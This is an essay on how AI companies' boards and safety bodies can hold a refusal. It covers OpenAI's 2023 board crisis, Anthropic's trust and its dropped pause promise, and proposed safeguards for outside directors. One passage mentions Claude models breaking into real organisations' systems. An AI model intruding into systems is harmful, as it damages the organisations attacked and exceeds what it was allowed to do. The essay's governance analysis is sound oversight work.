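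The directors could still have refused to give in. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. That was logical, since the mission is to benefit humanity, not to preserve the company. But Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology. OpenAI's staff could have continued their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no power, so letting OpenAI collapse would have achieved little for safety.

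Over the weekend the remaining directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. The talks were very short, and Sutskever opposed the idea. Microsoft might have been able to block the merger anyway. Under a 2019 memo in the court documents, OpenAI's investors had to approve any merger or dissolution, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of the investors' money. If those terms still applied, the directors could remove the chief executive on their own but needed Microsoft's approval to merge or close the company.

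None of the four was an externally appointed director. The nonprofit's board chose its own members and also oversaw the business, so no separate body appointed them. The case shows that directors with enough votes, most of whom held no shares, can still lose to people with neither votes nor shares. An outside appointer would have faced the same threats from staff and Microsoft, but it could have insisted on choosing the new directors and might have asked for better evidence before the vote.

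The crisis also provides little evidence of what would happen if a single outside director tried to delay a model, because nobody had asked these directors to approve one. Employees who would leave over the loss of a popular chief executive might well tolerate a month's delay for another test.

Oversight can end up weaker after a board loses such a fight. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who left. OpenAI disbanded two of its safety teams in 2024, and almost half of its safety researchers had left by that October, according to *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024). The company was also becoming more commercial, so the board's defeat may not have caused all of this.

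### The same pressures in 2026

The table compares OpenAI during the crisis with the two companies in late 2026. The figures for Anthropic's cash and commitments come from Mowshowitz.

| | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI in 2026 | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Held valuable shares and had an offer from Microsoft | Still hold valuable shares, and more rivals could hire them | Hold shares, and can vote on one of the trust's directors |
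| Capital | Mostly from Microsoft | From many investors, with a listing in prospect | About $131 billion in hand |
| Computing power | One supplier | Several suppliers | Several suppliers, with commitments of about $800 billion |

OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft. It signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business in November 2025, so no single company can cut off all its computing power. But having more suppliers also means a departing team could find chips in more places. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, so a team that moved to Microsoft could probably still continue much of its work.

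The staff have even more to lose. Sutskever, who left in 2024, testified that his stake was worth about $7 billion. The nonprofit also has more to lose, since OpenAI's lawyer valued its stake at about $200 billion during the trial. Its directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions, but they could sincerely believe that losing $200 billion would harm the mission.

Anthropic is safer from a sudden loss of funding. Its cash would cover the commitments that fall due by September 2027, so a short delay to one model would not bankrupt it. But its total commitments are about six times its cash, and a long pause would soon worry its suppliers. Two of them, Amazon and Google, also build competing models and could hire Anthropic's researchers.

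The directors appointed by Anthropic's trust would have particular trouble dismissing Dario Amodei. Sam Altman was one of several OpenAI founders and had no special voting rights, while Amodei and his six co-founders elect three of Anthropic's directors and all still work there. If they left together, the company would lose most of its leaders, though the trust would keep its majority on the board.

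### Anthropic's promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It raised $30 billion from investors the same month. According to the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced the promise with regular risk reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and safety goals that it called non-binding. Under the new policy, Anthropic envisages pausing only if it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is material.

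One reasonable argument for the change was that a pause by one company does little if its rivals continue. Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director, who had since joined Anthropic, reportedly added that the strict promise put pressure on staff to play down what their models could do. He may well be right, since an honest test result could have forced a pause. But the new version lets Anthropic avoid a pause by concluding that a competitor is ahead, and the company has a financial incentive to believe this because stopping would cost billions.

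Anthropic's board had to approve the change after consulting the trust. The directors appointed by the trust did not yet have a majority, and if the chief executive could already break ties, they could not have blocked the change even by voting together. Board minutes are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether these directors resisted, won the risk reports as a concession or agreed.

During their brief majority in April and May, the trust's directors could have voted to restore the promise. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing, Anthropic was still unwilling to slow down alone in October. The directors probably accepted the new policy, or at least did not think it was worth fighting the founders over.

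Even less is clear about how the board responded after Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, KSL reported. The trust chose both of them, so the committee would be a natural place for it to have influence. There is no known public account of what the committee's members or the trustees asked Anthropic to change. The board could publish the changes it required after each serious incident, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

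The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, according to Kahn. In August 2026 one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he had been lenient with Anthropic, but a temporary ban on working for the company after leaving makes as much sense for trustees as for directors.

In announcing Ben Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic defended the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". The company plans to publish such a report every year, and this one ends with a commentary by the trust. When Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson left the trust, both praised the company's commitment to safety in a statement that Anthropic published. Their opinion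 deserves some weight because they had seen far more than outsiders have, but people rarely criticise an organisation in its own announcement of their departure.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's promise to pause was likely to become very costly, and the company dropped it before it had to pause. The evidence for the trust would be stronger if its directors had once made Anthropic delay a valuable model.

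### Has OpenAI's safety committee delayed a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, but it doesn't normally make the release decision. Stokel-Walker explains in the magazine Tech Policy Press that an internal group first recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough. An approved model is released unless the committee intervenes.

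The committee is not publicly known to have delayed a release. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and change, to allow more safety tests. His announcement did not mention the committee. The committee may have asked for the delay, or managers may have decided on it themselves, possibly because they expected the committee to object.

An effective committee may seldom use its power to delay releases, because managers may fix problems before it meets. A lack of visible delays is therefore only weak evidence that a committee is ineffective. Suppose an effective committee would visibly delay one release in 20 and an ineffective one would delay none. Someone who at first thought the two equally likely would, after ten releases without a visible delay, still see a 37% chance that the committee is effective.

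OpenAI could easily show how much the committee affects releases by publishing three numbers each year: how many releases it reviewed, how often it asked for another test or safeguard, and how many days this added. If the committee reviewed ten models and asked for nothing, it should explain why. As the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, outsiders struggle to judge how well such companies are governed because they have to disclose so little.

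Aprill thinks the 2025 agreement with California protects the public better than OpenAI's earlier plans, but worries that the profits will sway directors who sit on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, which was a useful step. He is also an observer on the company's board.

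Anthropic's position is even less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the company's prospectus that requires managers to refer a dangerous release to the board. He called the choice of trustees a gamble on their character.

### Making a refusal hold

Harvard law scholar Roberto Tallarita has long doubted that unusual boards can restrain the profit motive. According to Caputo, he thinks the pressure for profit will eliminate any safety team unless the company's basic structure includes a power that can counterbalance the chief executive. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) returned to the question with him in November, discussing what would make a safety commitment last even in stark conflict with profit.

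Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit can both replace directors. But OpenAI's nonprofit also had this power in 2023, when its board fired Sam Altman as CEO and reinstated him within days. A director needs some way to keep a refusal in force through the following week, when people who oppose it will press for a reversal.

Directors have more leverage when they refuse permission for something that others cannot easily do without it. A court can forbid a company to release a model, and staff who leave cannot lawfully take the model with them, but a court cannot make 700 people work for a chief executive they reject. An outside director should therefore normally ask for a delay, and seek to dismiss the chief executive only if he hides information or ignores the delay.

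An externally appointed director who votes to remove a chief executive or delay a model should publish her reasons at once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, even a page with three examples that the directors had checked would have given employees something to judge. For a delayed model, the statement could name the missing test and the date by which the company could finish it. Details of a security flaw would have to stay private, and lawyers would want to remove any accusation she could not prove. Whoever appoints the director should agree on a format with the company in advance, so that the two sides do not spend the first two days after a decision arguing about what she may say.

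The director should also notify a regulator the same day, and the company should have to notify the regulator again before lifting the delay. If OpenAI's directors had told Delaware's attorney general what they were doing, the attorney general, who is responsible for protecting the charity, could have asked why OpenAI's largest investor was screening the new directors. A regulator might leak the news or side with the company, but someone in government would know if the company reversed the decision.

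An attorney general's power to go to court is most useful when a company openly disobeys. If OpenAI released a model that its committee had halted, the breach of its agreement with California would be easy to prove. The power is much less useful if the committee members give in to pressure, because nobody has broken a rule. To address this, the agreement could require the committee to give written reasons whenever it lifts a halt. Anthropic has no comparable agreement, and a state could ask for one.

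In 2023, nobody had the power to dismiss the four directors, yet three of them left as part of a deal. Protecting directors from removal would therefore not have been enough, and the appointer should also control what happens to an empty seat. It could leave the seat empty for 30 days, during which its remaining directors would hold the vote, and refuse any candidate proposed by the chief executive or a large investor.

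Caputo wants similar protection for safety staff, modelled on independent agencies such as the US central bank. The board would have to approve the people who judge a model's risks, management could not easily dismiss them, and their funding would not depend on the company's growth. He accepts that this would slow decisions and leave less money for useful products. The protection would also help an outside director, whose case for refusing depends on the staff's evidence.

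A contract for computing power could state that a safety delay of up to 90 days is not a default and does not allow the supplier to withhold chips. Suppliers would want a higher price for this, but the increase should be small if such delays are rare. The company could also keep enough cash to pay its bills for the same period. Neither measure would stop a rival from hiring the company's staff.

A director who is still overruled can resign and say why. Toner and McCauley gave their fullest public accounts only months after they left, when the new board was already in place. Speaking out immediately would have had more effect, but they would still have lost their seats. Resignation is therefore a last resort, and it works best if the appointer can quickly appoint a replacement who will make the same demand. A director's contract should let her publish a short statement without the company's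 permission.
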